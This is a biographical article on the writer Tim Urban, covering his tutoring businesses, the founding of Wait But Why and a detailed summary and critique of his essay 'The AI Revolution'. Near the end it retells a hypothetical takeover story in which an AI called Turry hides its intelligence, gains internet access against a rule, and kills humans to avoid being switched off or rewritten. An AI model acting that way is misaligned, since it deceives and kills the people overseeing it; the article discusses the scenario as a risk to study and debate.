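# Tim Urban: from Harvard and a tutoring company to Wait But Why

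## Harvard, a first blog and a tutoring company, 2000 to 2013

Tim Urban is an American writer and illustrator, known for Wait But Why, a blog of very long articles with stick-figure drawings. He founded it in 2013 with Andrew Finn, a childhood friend who was already his business partner. In the public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI), he is known mainly for "The AI Revolution", a two-part essay of January 2015 about how machines might come to far exceed human intelligence and what could follow. It became one of the most-read popular introductions to the subject. By the start of 2018, his posts on AI, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and why nobody has seen aliens had been read millions of times, according to Y Combinator (2018), a startup investor that interviewed him for its podcast. Urban said in the interview that two students had come up to him after a talk at MIT, one about to join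 the rocket company SpaceX and the other about to start a job in AI, both because of his posts. He came to AI as a layman, having studied government, tried to become a film composer and spent most of his twenties building a tutoring company.

### Harvard

Urban grew up in Newton, Massachusetts, and graduated from Harvard in 2004. In an interview for Catherine Sinow's *Tim, The Article* (2022), he said he got into Harvard because he was good at a game. First-year high school grades did not matter much, so he settled for middling ones, then made sure his grades were very good from the second year to the middle of the last. Each class had its own rules. Spanish meant memorizing a lot just before the exam, and English meant writing a thesis statement the way the teacher liked it. At Harvard he met many others who had mastered the same game, and he did not think they were the smartest people around.

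This can hardly be the whole story, since Harvard rejects many applicants with excellent grades, and Urban was looking back about twenty years. But it fairly describes the market he entered after graduating, where his company sold help with college admission tests.

Urban studied government, Harvard's name for political science. He mentioned this at the start of his 2016 TED talk on procrastination because the subject had required him to write so many papers, according to Amara's subtitles to *Inside the mind of a master procrastinator*. Urban told Liberman (2018), in *Tim Urban writes Wait But Why*, that he started writing the longest of them, his ninety-page senior thesis, 72 hours before handing it in. The thesis passed, though by his own estimate it added nothing to knowledge.

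Urban wanted to compose for a living. In his last year he thought of applying to write the music for the Hasty Pudding show, a musical that Harvard students write and stage every year. Meaning Ring's *life advice from tim urban* (2019), a reprint of answers he gave for Tim Ferriss's book *Tribe of Mentors*, includes the story. Urban left the orientation session excited. Then the audition schedule arrived, and he saw on it the names of the previous year's composer and the student who had helped run the session. He assumed that one of the two would get the job and did not apply. Someone else got it. Urban told this as a low-stakes lesson about unfounded assumptions.

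### Film music and tutoring in Los Angeles

After college Urban moved to Los Angeles to write film scores. To pay the bills, he tutored students after school, helping them with homework and preparing them for the SAT, a standard admission test for American colleges. He told Liberman that tutoring was a typical job for somebody trying to get into the arts there, since it paid and was not exhausting.

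Urban's composing career moved slowly. Film scoring had no set path, so beginners had to find their own work, and Urban, at 22, kept putting that off. Occasionally a friend knew someone with a film that needed music, and Urban thought he did those jobs well. Tutoring took much less initiative. Referrals brought in new students, he never turned anyone down, and before long he was running a small company. He has called working hard on his side job a classic procrastinator's move.

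Urban gave another reason to Jay Clouse, who hosts a podcast about making a living from creative work. He would write music he was proud of, and then the film would have bad dialogue over it, which felt like an insult. He decided his ego could not take it. The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different periods. Procrastination explains why the career never got going in his early twenties. The complaint about dialogue, which came up when Clouse asked whether he had ever proposed film scoring to Finn as a joint venture, helps explain why he did not go back to it later. He also objected on business grounds that a film composer provides a service to directors, which leaves nothing for a partner to own half of.

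He kept up other kinds of music for years. In the spring of 2007, Matt Webb Mitovich interviewed him for *Apprentice's Tim* after his dismissal from the sixth season of *The Apprentice*, the NBC reality show in which contestants competed for a job with Donald Trump. He said that he and the composer Glen Ballard had just finished an album of his piano pieces and that composing was what he really wanted to do. After moving to New York in 2009, he joined the BMI Lehman Engel workshop, which pairs composers with lyricists to develop musicals, and worked on a musical of his own. He told Clouse that this also had poor business prospects, because a musical takes about five years to write and may never be staged.

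### Underneath the Turban

Urban wrote his first blog, Underneath the Turban, from 2005 to 2011. The title was a pun on his name. The blog was a side project, and he told Liberman he spent five to ten hours a week on it but told Clouse he spent five or fewer. In the Y Combinator interview, he described it as a classic blog where he would write about his day or rant about something, and said very few people had read it. He also said he hadn't researched those posts as thoroughly as his later ones.

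Most of the posts were short, and many were lists. One series, about things he did not understand, had nineteen items per post and reached a sixth volume. Urban has pointed out with some annoyance that he was writing lists before BuzzFeed, the website that made them a staple of low-quality online articles. He still thinks lists are a good form for both writers and readers, but he thinks BuzzFeed overused them.

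Other entries drew on odd episodes in his own life. Sinow singled out one about his student years, when he spent twelve days in a windowless room as a study subject to earn $3,500 for a trip to Asia. An anonymous reader, in Pink Elephant Musings' *Behind the Curtains* (2007), came for his accounts of the auditions and filming of *The Apprentice* but read nearly every entry, finding them interesting and above all funny. This is one fan's opinion, but it was written before Urban had a reputation as a writer that could have influenced it. The same post identifies the contestant as the Harvard graduate who owned a tutoring company and played the piano.

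The blog was still online in 2022, and Urban compared it to a tattoo of his old self. He had gone back and deleted the swearing, which he thinks made it a little less funny.

Bill Simmons, a sports columnist devoted to Boston teams, first showed Urban how he might write. Simmons was at the height of his popularity while Urban, also a Boston fan, was in college. Urban liked that Simmons wrote articles the way he would write an email to his friends. When Urban began blogging, he said, it never crossed his mind to write like a journalist or follow a formula.

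He also looked at successful bloggers he respected. He named Allie Brosh, who tells comic stories with crude drawings in *Hyperbole and a Half*; Randall Munroe, who draws the stick-figure webcomic *xkcd*; and Jason Kottke, an early blogger who collects and comments on links. Urban does not describe his own stick figures as borrowed from Brosh or Munroe. He admired how closely each blog fitted its creator's personality, and concluded that he should avoid studying other people's styles and push his own further.

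Urban told Clouse that his drawings began with the tutoring business. The company had tablets that its tutors used to write on an online whiteboard while explaining math problems to remote students. At about two one morning, while finishing a blog post in his office, Urban noticed one of the tablets and tried adding a drawing. His readers, many of them friends, were delighted, so he made more. The post was probably a late one on Underneath the Turban, since the online company dates from 2011 and the blog ended that year.

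### Launch Education Group and ArborBridge

Urban and Finn had known each other since childhood, and Urban calls Finn his oldest friend. Finn earned a bachelor's degree in business at the University of Michigan, according to *People at ArborBridge*, a page on the startup recruiting site Wellfound. He and Urban built two tutoring companies, Launch Education Group and then ArborBridge.

Most accounts date the founding of Launch Education Group to 2007, but Urban told Liberman that he started a tutoring company in 2005 and took Finn on as a partner in 2007. According to answers reprinted by Meaning Ring, he started a small test-preparation company in his first year out of college. Since he graduated in 2004, that would have been in 2004 or 2005. Most likely, Urban was already running his own business when Finn joined, and 2007 marks the start of their joint company.

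Launch sold tutoring for the SAT, the ACT and similar tests to students preparing for college, the same group Urban had been teaching on his own. Urban has said that he and Finn grew the company by holding their own pay flat, since they were single, in their twenties and without serious financial obligations. After a good year, when each of them could have taken a $25,000 raise, they hired someone for $50,000 instead. After a great year they hired three or four people. Urban credits this discipline mostly to Finn.

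By the time Urban turned 30, the company had twenty employees. He guessed that its revenue was ten times what it would have been if the founders had raised their salaries every year. That guess is less reliable than the headcount. Nobody can check it, because it compares the company with a hypothetical one and Urban gave no actual revenue. He has said that the freedom this growth gave him at 30 let him become a full-time writer.

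ArborBridge followed in 2011, the year given in Built In's *ArborBridge*, a company profile that lists a head office in Los Angeles and a second office in New York. It was the online sister of Launch, and it catered to students abroad who planned to attend college in the United States. A tutor and a student met one to one over the internet. Wellfound's *ArborBridge careers* puts its reach at more than fifty countries and gives a long list of services beyond the SAT and ACT:

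- Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take for college credit;
- the SAT Subject Tests;
- the ISEE and SSAT, which are admission tests for private schools;
- graduate entrance exams;
- ordinary school subjects.

The text is the company's own advertising, so its claim to have the most sophisticated diagnostic algorithm in the industry deserves little weight. The range of products and the number of countries are easier to believe. The company does not appear large, with 38 employees listed on Built In and 11 to 50 on Wellfound.

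The parent group also owned CollegePlannerPro, software that independent college consultants use to run their practices. According to CollegePlannerPro's *ArborBridge*, consultants who switched on the ArborBridge module could give their students free supervised practice tests, with reports that carried the consultant's logo. The tests presumably also brought ArborBridge customers, since they showed families where a student was weak and ArborBridge sold tutoring.

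In March 2014 the partners merged Launch into ArborBridge and kept the ArborBridge name. Urban had stopped working there day to day the year before. Finn continued to run the company full-time until its sale in 2021. Sinow reports the sale but names neither a buyer nor a price, so what the two founders earned from the company remains unknown.

Urban had grown restless well before the merger. In his New York years he spent about half his time on the business, a quarter on the musical-theater workshop and a quarter on blogging, and he told Liberman that he was "doing everything badly". He has said that he did not much like his life between the ages of 22 and 31, even though it looked good from the outside. The quality of the job persuaded him to leave. He was working with his best friend on what felt like a big strategy game, and they hired people they enjoyed being around. He reasoned that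 if he still badly wanted to do something else, the wish was real and no improvement in the job would change it. In 2013 he stopped working at the tutoring company and turned to a new blog, with Finn still as his partner.

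## Founding Wait But Why and finding its style, 2013 to 2014

By 2013 Urban wanted to do creative work full time but also to keep working with Finn, so his next project had to be creative enough for him and enough of a business for Finn. He told Clouse that writing poetry and putting it in a drawer would not have been much of a partnership. A website for articles suited them both.

Urban and Finn agreed that Urban would write full time while Finn kept growing the tutoring company. Each would advise the other, and Urban wanted to make Finn's half of the blog worth owning. They thought they might hire a team of writers later.

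Urban gave Davis a more practical account in *How Do You Make a Living, Email Newsletter Writer?*, an October 2014 interview for *Pacific Standard*. He said that by 2013 the tutoring company had a staff good enough to free its founders to try something new, and that a blog cost almost nothing to start because he would write it himself. He did not say who paid his living costs, but the money most likely came from the tutoring company, since the blog earned nothing at first.

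The founders' premise came from a complaint about the internet. Urban told the critic Virginia Heffernan, in Next Big Idea Club's *Authenticity in the Age of Clickbait*, that when he wanted to understand a new piece of science, he would read ten articles and find the same 600 words in all of them. Readers shared the rare long piece that was good, even though most people assumed that nobody would read anything long on a screen. The two founders could not publish as much as BuzzFeed, so they aimed to publish better articles.

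Urban later developed this into a theory of readers, which he explained to Clouse. Some people dislike an article or think it is fine, and leave. Others like it enough to come back or join the email list. A few love it and send it to particular friends, insisting that they read it. If 20 percent of readers belong to that last group instead of 2 percent, he said, the article spreads a hundred times as far. He did not show the arithmetic, but it works if the article is shared in two rounds and ten times as many readers pass it on in each. The figure is an illustration, and Urban did not claim to have measured it.

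### The first posts

Urban took months to get from the idea to a first post. He told Heffernan that he procrastinated more on this blog than on Underneath the Turban because he took it more seriously. The site went live in July 2013 with *7 Ways to Be Insufferable on Facebook*.

Urban begins that post with a Facebook status that a friend had forwarded to him, a long New Year's summary of somebody's wonderful 2012. He asks why it made him wince and concludes that a status is annoying if it mainly serves its author and does nothing for anyone reading it. He names five motives for such statuses, including image crafting and loneliness, and sorts the statuses into seven types. "The Cryptic Cliffhanger", for example, is a hint at big news from someone who wants others to ask about it. The post ends on a darker note, with Urban estimating that 10 or 15 of a person's 800 Facebook friends love them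 and the rest do not much care about that person's day.

Urban admitted choosing the headline to get attention, and it does look like a BuzzFeed headline. But the post was a couple of thousand words long, while his old ones had rarely passed a thousand. He deliberately left his name off the early posts because anonymity was fun and let him write about anything.

On September 9, 2013, Urban published *Why Generation Y Yuppies Are Unhappy*. He was openly trying for a hit and had asked himself which topics might become popular. The post follows Lucy, an imaginary young professional, and uses the formula that happiness equals reality minus expectations. Lucy's grandparents lived through the Depression and taught her parents to want a secure career. The economy boomed, her parents did better than they had expected, and they told Lucy she could be whatever she wanted. She therefore expects a career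 that is fulfilling as well as secure, and she expects to outdo everyone else soon. A few years after college, her life falls short of these expectations, and on Facebook she mostly sees people whose careers are going well. Urban advises her to stay ambitious, stop thinking she is special and ignore everyone else.

The post offers little evidence. Urban cites the writer Cal Newport, who observed from Google's record of phrases in print that "follow your passion" had caught on only in the previous twenty years. He also quotes Paul Harvey, a professor at the University of New Hampshire, on the inflated self-image of young workers. Urban assumes that this generation was unhappier than earlier ones, but neither source shows this. Readers probably shared the post because they recognized the feeling it described.

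They shared it widely. By Urban's account, the email list grew from 300 names to 30,000 that week. According to a speaker biography from Next Big Idea Club, it was the most shared and most commented-on article on Facebook that month, though such biographies are promotional. Interview requests arrived, and Urban put his name on the site.

Some accounts call this the blog's second post, but Urban told Clouse it was "post 10 or 12". The blog's dates support his account. A list of popular posts on *The Dinner Table*, Wait But Why's discussion page, dates "Putting Time in Perspective" to August 22, more than two weeks before the Gen Y post. The Gen Y post was therefore the third at the earliest. Urban was then publishing every Monday and Thursday, and both dates fit that schedule. If he kept to it, he published four more posts between the two, so tenth or twelfth is quite plausible.

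Urban credits the success of the Gen Y post partly to lucky timing, and he thinks the same article might have gone nowhere a year later. Facebook was also selling promotion to publishers very cheaply in 2013. He recalled that about $500 put a post into roughly half a million news feeds, and that Facebook was by far the blog's biggest source of readers.

In May 2014 the site published a post on why nobody has seen aliens. Both founders expected it to please only a few enthusiasts, but it became one of the site's most popular posts. Urban concluded that his interests were less odd than he had thought. He stopped looking for viral topics and began writing for an imagined stadium full of people like himself.

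### From twice a week to "every sometimes"

Urban has given differing accounts of how long the founders meant the posts to be. He told Davis in 2014 that they had wanted a site for long-form content, but he told Clouse in 2021 that they had not planned to publish long, deep pieces. In 2013, "long" probably meant about two thousand words. In Wait But Why's *Trying Something Different With the Schedule* (2015), he wrote that he was naturally thorough but had never planned to go so deep into each topic.

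According to the same post, publishing twice a week became exhausting as the posts grew, so the founders changed the line at the top of the site to promise a new post every Tuesday. Urban, a perfectionist, spent the extra days working on each post. He stayed up all night at least once almost every week and still finished late, and the promise became "Tuesday(ish)".

In Wait But Why's *Our Most Popular Posts of 2014*, Urban recalled his New Year's resolution to publish his Tuesday posts on Tuesday, and estimated that he had since done so "between 0 and 2 times". That seems about right, since of the five 2014 posts in the dated list of popular posts, two went up on a Wednesday, two on a Friday and one on a Sunday.

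The blog had 35 long posts in 2014, or about one every ten days, so it had stopped being weekly well before Urban admitted it. Four of the ten most popular posts of 2013 had a number in the title, like a BuzzFeed list, but only one of the top ten of 2014 did. The subjects changed too, and the 2014 top ten includes a history of Iraq from Muhammad to the Islamic State, a guide to tipping, and a chart showing a human life as a grid of weeks.

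In March 2015 Urban stopped promising a new post every week. The promise had made him feel guilty about spending three weeks on a post, so he had mostly avoided very large topics. He had also avoided small ones, because a two-day post did not seem big enough to be the only one that week. From then on he would post "sometimes", which might mean two days or three weeks after the last post.

Urban does not recommend starting out with an irregular schedule. He told Clouse that a regular schedule helped build his audience, and that a weekly deadline forced him to publish posts he would otherwise have kept polishing. Publishing often also gave him more chances to get lucky. Once he had a large email list, he could publish irregularly because he could reach his readers whenever he finished something.

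### Readers and income

The subscriber list kept growing after its first week, though far more slowly. Davis reported more than 61,000 subscribers in October 2014. By March 2015 the list had 106,000, and the site had 1.6 million visitors a month, according to a *Fast Company* article excerpted in *How to write long-form articles that go absolutely viral*. Burns (2016) reported half a million subscribers and over a million monthly visitors in *What makes one million people read, share and subscribe to a blog?* A more recent speaker biography, VAST Data's *Tim Urban*, lists over 600,000 subscribers but only half a million monthly visitors, the same visitor figure Sinow gave in 2022.

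These outlets may have counted differently, but subscriptions clearly rose while monthly traffic fell by about two thirds from its early 2015 level. Fewer posts would explain much of the fall. Urban also came to care less about going viral and more about pleasing the readers he already had.

The blog was losing money in its early days. Urban told Davis that he planned to break even, so that the site would stop being a "money-flushing toilet". Reader donations and sales of shirts and posters from a first version of a shop paid for one employee's salary and some other costs, such as work on the site. *Time*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Huffington Post* and others republished some posts, but the founders had not pursued any larger partnership with a media company.

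Later the blog took regular contributions from readers through Patreon, and the shop added mugs, phone cases and wrapping paper. Podbean's notes for an interview with Urban describe a site that made money without banner ads. In 2016 a writer for The Missing Slate, a literary magazine, guessed that Wait But Why was one of the most profitable blogs on the internet, but admitted not knowing the numbers. Urban's remarks to Davis, which are better evidence, describe a popular site still trying to cover its costs more than a year after its launch.

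### The stick figures

Urban brought the drawings to Wait But Why from Underneath the Turban, where he had first tried out a drawing tablet belonging to one of his tutors. He told Heffernan that he drew himself that night with a thin beard he had grown. He had felt magnificent stroking it until he looked in the mirror and saw a teenager with a wispy mustache. He wanted to show both how it felt and how it looked, and a crude drawing could exaggerate both. His next five posts all had drawings.

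Heffernan thought the unpretentious stick figures set the tone for the reader. She felt "halfway into the joke" before she had read much, whereas a *New Yorker* cartoon made her want to judge whether it was funny.

The drawings also provide part of the explanation. In the Gen Y post, Urban repeatedly stops at a colon and finishes the thought with a picture, so the text would be incomplete without the drawings. Lucy's parents imagine a career as a green lawn. Her generation wants flowers on the lawn, and each member of it privately expects a unicorn on top. In the first post, Urban uses a diagram of nested circles to make both the joke and the argument. The circles run from the parts of your life that interest you, through those that interest your mother and your good friends, to the tiny part that interests most of your Facebook friends.

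Urban creates characters for a similar reason. He told Clouse that readers forget an abstract account of two conflicting impulses within a week but may remember two characters permanently.

Urban draws slowly. He looks up pictures online to see how things should look, and he might spend four hours on a drawing the post could do without, because the drawing will still be there after the four hours are over. He has called himself a reverse Bob Ross, referring to the television painter who finished a handsome landscape within a short program. Sinow reports that Urban grades his skill with his drawing software at B-minus, up from an F when he did not know how to use layers.

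### How Urban researches a post

Urban described his method to Davis in 2014 as a longer version of getting lost on the internet and telling his friends about it afterwards. A post took 40 to 80 hours. He started with subjects that interested him and that he had heard other people discuss. Readers also supplied some. In Wait But Why's *Mailbag #1*, he answered short questions and put the ones that needed long answers on a list of possible future posts.

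Urban described his initial research most fully to Y Combinator, using a later post on cryonics as his example. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He began by searching for answers to every question he had, each in its own browser tab. He asked what cryonics is, what it costs, whether it works and whether it is a scam. He opened about eight links from each page of results without choosing among them, which gave him 70 or 80 pages to read. He considered none of them a great source, but together they taught him the basics and where people disagreed.

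As Urban read, he copied facts, figures and opinions into one large document. He put each counter-opinion directly under the opinion it disputed. He also wrote down comparisons as they occurred to him, such as one between cryonics and long-term care for a patient.

By then he knew he did not understand why freezing damages cells but vitrification, which turns the body's fluids into a glass-like solid without ice crystals, does not. He spent half an hour learning why water expands when it freezes, then read about how clinics vitrify embryos and how antifreeze works in a car. He went through the questions and answers on the website of Alcor, a cryonics company, and then a competitor's, since Alcor had a stake in the answers. The competitor had a similar stake, so he set aside a long session for the skeptics. He also called a doctor friend he knew would be doubtful and argued for cryonics.

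Urban rates his knowledge of a subject from one to ten, where ten is the world's leading expert. He starts at two or three and aims for about six. At six, he told Clouse, he could take questions from a lay audience for two hours but could not sit on a panel of experts or teach a college course. He would rather reach six on fifty subjects than eight on three.

He then reconstructs the route he took for the reader, removing the dead ends and adding jokes and pictures. If he went from doubt to excitement and then cooled a little, he includes that too, because he expects readers to go through the same stages. Finding a beginning, middle and end takes him a long time, and typing is a small part of the work.

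Urban wants readers to gain a foundation. Mazur (2015), in *my favorite blog*, quotes him comparing knowledge to a tree, where new facts are branches that fall away without a trunk to hold on to.

The weakness of this approach is that Urban explains fields he has only just learned. Burns wrote that Urban was not an expert on anything he wrote about, and Urban agrees. He told Y Combinator that he could not advise a cryonics company on its techniques, but he could explain the science to a layman and give the opposing views. He thinks many subjects are not especially hard, but seem so because everyone writes 800 words about them when they need 10,000. On research topics, he tries not to argue for a side, since any conviction he had would come from somebody he had read. He prefers to credit that person and set out both cases, as two lawyers would for a jury.

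That is a fair defense of explaining things at length, but the comparison with a jury is too generous. In court, a judge keeps out bad evidence and each side questions the other's witnesses. Urban finds his own witnesses, largely through Google, and then asks which side seems more factual, reasonable and humble, though a person can be all three and still be wrong. He faulted some skeptics for speaking of freezing bodies, which anyone who had read about cryonics would know is not the procedure. But a biologist could use the wrong word and still be right that nobody will ever revive the patient.

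Urban told Clouse that beginners overrate themselves, and that people at level two or three feel like they are at six or seven. He could make the same mistake at a higher level, and questions from laymen would not reveal it because laymen know less than he does.

Some readers have acted on what he wrote. Sinow reports that Alcor quoted the cryonics post on its front page. A commenter on the blog claimed to have heard from Alcor's former president that at least 25 people had signed up because of the post. Urban has also signed up.

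## How AI entered his writing, 2014 to 2017

Urban's first big success with a scientific subject was Wait But Why's *The Fermi Paradox* (2014), the post on aliens that surprised both founders that May. It begins with the starry sky, which fills some people with awe and gives Urban an "existential meltdown". The title refers to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was. If our galaxy holds 100,000 or more intelligent civilizations, some of them ought to be sending signals, but SETI, the search for such signals, has never detected one. One possible answer is the Great Filter, a stage between the beginnings of life and a galaxy-wide civilization that almost no life gets past. Gruber (2014) quoted Urban's explanation of it the next month on the technology blog Daring Fireball. Seven years later the post was still the site's third most popular, according to Boing Boing's *why not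 take a moment to ponder the fermi paradox* (2021).

Readers of Urban's astronomy posts suggested that he write about AI. He was skeptical at first. Films about evil robots struck him as unrealistic, and he could not see why anyone would build a dangerous machine or why its makers could not just unplug it. But he kept hearing intelligent people worry about AI, so he started reading about it, moving as usual from general questions to specialist sources.

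The research and writing took three weeks. In a note at the top of the essay on Wait But Why, Urban wrote that he could not believe what he was reading and had concluded that AI was by far the most important topic for the future. The text had also become so long that he split it in two. He published the first part of *The AI Revolution* (2015) on January 22 and the second on January 27.

Urban took most of the ideas from two writers. The account of accelerating progress and the hopeful vision of the future came from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who was then a director of engineering at Google. The account of the dangers came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, mostly from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Urban also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* as the best overview, and his reading list included skeptics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus and the philosopher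 Hubert Dreyfus.

### The argument of "The AI Revolution"

Part 1 begins with a time traveler bringing a man from 1750 to 2015. Urban writes that cars, phones and recorded music would shock the man so badly that he might die. If the man wanted to shock someone else as badly by bringing them to 1750, going back to 1500 would not be enough, because a visitor from then would find 1750 strange but survive. He would need a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC, who would have to go back more than 100,000 years to do the same to someone else. Urban calls each of these distances a "Die Progress Unit". They get shorter over time, which illustrates what Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, the idea that more advanced societies progress faster because they are more advanced.

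Urban then divides AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) equals or beats people at one kind of task, and in 2015 it already ran spam filters, set airline fares and played the best chess in the world. He thought ANI could at worst cause isolated disasters, like the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market briefly lost $1 trillion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be at least as capable as a human at every intellectual task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than any human. To get from ANI to AGI, researchers would need more computing power and a way to make a computer smart, perhaps by copying the brain.

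Urban expected the step from AGI to ASI to be much quicker, because of an intelligence explosion. An AI as smart as the village idiot improves itself until it is as smart as Einstein. It is then better at improving itself, so each leap is larger than the last. Kottke (2015) quoted this passage in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a post on his blog, which was one of those Urban had looked to when he was starting out. In Urban's most extreme example, the AI becomes 170,000 times more intelligent than a human within hours.

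In Part 2, Urban explains what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than a human. A machine that thought like a human but a million times faster could do a decade's thinking in about five minutes, but he considers speed the lesser advantage. A chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not assemble a complicated model using tools and instructions, because chimps lack the human capacity for language and abstract reasoning. A chimp can see a skyscraper but cannot grasp that anybody built it. Urban draws animals on a staircase of intelligence, with humans one small step above chimps, and asks readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans. We would not understand such a machine's work even if it tried to explain it to us. An intelligence explosion would take the machine far above the top of the staircase he drew.

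Urban concludes from this that nobody can know what an ASI would do, and that anyone who claims to know does not understand the idea. He then spends much of the post on what one would probably do. The two can be reconciled if the uncertainty is about methods, just as a novice cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Even so, his claim that nobody can know what an ASI would do is too strong for the argument that follows.

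Urban draws on Bostrom to explain the stakes. He pictures every species walking along a balance beam, with extinction on one side. About 99.9 percent of all species have fallen off that side, and none has come back. Bostrom thinks a species could also fall off the other side and become permanently safe from extinction, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably knock humanity off one side or the other. Urban therefore asks when ASI will arrive and which way we will fall.

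### The forecasts

To estimate when human-level AI would arrive, Urban relied mainly on a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who asked hundreds of AI experts by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. He supported this with a poll Barrat had taken at an annual AGI conference, whose attendees presumably take the idea more seriously than most of their colleagues. In that poll, 42 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2030 and another 25 percent by 2050.

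The essay's date for ASI, 2060, is less solid. The experts in the first survey gave a 10 percent chance that ASI would follow AGI within two years and a 75 percent chance that it would do so within thirty. Urban guessed that they would have given a 50 percent chance for twenty years, and added that to the median AGI date of 2040. His guess is reasonable, since a straight line between the two answers gives about nineteen years, but no expert had named 2060, and adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total. Urban explained his calculation, but later in the same post he wrote that the median expert put the arrival of ASI at 2060. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a talk he gave at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, also lists 2060 as the median expert prediction.

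Forecasters still disagreed widely in late 2026. Some expected AI to match the best human experts within a few years, and others expected it to take a decade or more.

### Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue

Urban drew a map of expert opinion, with the expected date on one axis and the expected outcome on the other. He placed the experts he had read on the map using his own judgment, not a poll, and more than three quarters of them fell into two areas.

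People on Confident Corner expect things to go well. They follow Kurzweil, who forecast AGI by 2029 and a transformed world by 2045. An ASI could end disease and hunger and reverse climate change. It could also stop aging, which Urban compares to the wear on a car that would run forever if every part were replaced as it wore out. Tiny machines in the blood would do the repairs, and people would gradually become artificial. Urban badly wanted this to be true. He admitted that experts who thought Kurzweil was far off probably outnumbered those who agreed with him three to one, but he was surprised that many critics objected only to the assumption that humanity would reach ASI safely.

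People on Anxious Avenue think very good and very bad outcomes are both plausible. They fear existential risk, which usually means extinction. Urban rules out the film version, in which a machine becomes evil, and tells a story of his own instead.

Robotica, a startup with fifteen people, builds a machine called Turry that handwrites cards reading "We love our customers." Its goal is to write and test as many notes as possible, as quickly as possible, and to keep getting better. Turry improves quickly and asks for samples of casual English. The engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, poison gas kills every human, and Turry covers the Earth in neat stacks of thank-you notes before sending probes to other planets to write more.

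Urban then explains the story. Turry had become superintelligent before it asked for internet access, and hid its intelligence to avoid suspicion. Its goal never changed. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a smarter machine would not grow bored with handwriting. Almost any large goal requires smaller ones, which Bostrom calls instrumental goals. Turry could not write notes if somebody switched it off or rewrote its code, so it killed the people who might. It also needed atoms, including those in human bodies. Urban compares its attitude toward people to ours toward our hair when we get a haircut.

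Urban showed why the obvious remedy, giving the machine a better goal, is hard. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. A fixed moral code would hold humanity to the morals of 2015 forever. The best attempt he found was by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that the machine do what we would want if we knew more and were more like the people we wished to be. Urban was uneasy about relying on a computer to interpret that instruction.

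Researching AI also made Urban much less sure that intelligent aliens exist, which he had leaned toward believing. An ASI like Turry could wipe out the species that built it, but it would not work as a Great Filter, because it would go on to spread across its galaxy, where others would notice it. If intelligent species tend to build such machines, the fact that we see no sign of them suggests there are few intelligent species.

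In the conclusion he worried that developers were racing to be first and that there was more money in building AI than in making it safe. The first ASI might be able to suppress every later one, which would leave only one chance to get it right, so he wanted everyone to slow down and be extremely careful. But he felt less patient when he thought about not dying, and about how annoying it would be if someone cured death just after he died. He had been going back and forth for a month, and he ended by asking readers to talk about it.

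### Reception

The first part had 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second came out. By January 2016, about 2.5 million people had read the essay. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, had already been writing for specialists about AI risk. They welcomed the essay, and one of them correctly guessed that it would be the standard popular introduction for years. Writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Guan (2015) recommended it in *Wait But Why* as a "perfect primer for the layperson".

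BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made an audio version of Part 1 of Urban's essay. *Unit 2*, a reading list from its course on AGI strategy, also includes Part 1 among the main readings. The list is undated, but its optional readings discuss *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, so students were still reading Urban's essay more than ten years after he wrote it. BlueDot has since reorganized the unit.

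### Muehlhauser's corrections

The most careful early response, *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015), came on May 20, 2015, and went through both parts passage by passage. Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, so he shared Urban's concern. He agreed with the posts in general, thanked Urban for them and called many of his own points nit-picky. Some corrected simple facts. For example, he answered "No we haven't" to Urban's statement that scientists had emulated the brain of a flatworm.

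Muehlhauser also pointed out that only a minority of experts expected a very quick jump from AGI to ASI, as Urban's own survey figures showed. A machine has to learn from the world, and even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer. He expected human engineers to do most of the work up to AGI, and said that almost nobody was then working directly on AI that could keep redesigning itself. These points about speed hurt the Turry story more than anything else in the reply. If the rise takes years, engineers have time to notice a mistake and try again, which makes the claim that humanity gets only one chance much weaker. A machine that improves slowly is still dangerous, though, because it could end up with the wrong goal.

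Urban had also made the experts seem to agree more than they did. The most-cited AI scientists in the survey gave 2050 as the median date for AGI, ten years later than the combined figure. Kurzweil's reputation for accurate predictions came from an 86 percent score he had given himself, and independent graders scored him much lower. Muehlhauser thought most AI scientists would say that Kurzweil's vision obviously could not happen. Many of the people on Anxious Avenue were gloomier than Urban's map showed, and put the chance of extinction from ASI at roughly 65 to 85 percent. A layman who learns a field from its most prominent writers can easily make this kind of mistake. It 
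has little effect on the essay's dates, but it weakens the repeated appeals to what "most experts" think.

Urban wrote that an AI's motivation is whatever its makers programmed. Muehlhauser replied that most AI programs of the time had no goal at all. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, followed a long list of rules for answering requests. Muehlhauser expected goals to become more important as machines acted more independently, because nobody can write a rule for every situation, so his objection applies to the programs of that time and doesn't refute the Turry story. Urban's claim also looks wrong for later systems, because developers now train models on examples and feedback and cannot be sure which goals the models pick up.

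Muehlhauser ended with what he thought might be his most important point. Urban had imagined developers who first get a simple AI to work and plan to revise its goal for safety later. Muehlhauser doubted that a new goal would be enough, because most designs may be impossible to make reliably safe with any goal. He asked readers to imagine a security expert with three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable. The expert can't do it because Microsoft built Windows to be cheap, flexible and easy to use, so his only hope is a different system that others have spent decades designing for security. In October 2017 Muehlhauser revised the passage to note that researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. If his doubt is justified, Urban's conclusion becomes more urgent, because safety work has to start before anyone knows how to build AGI.

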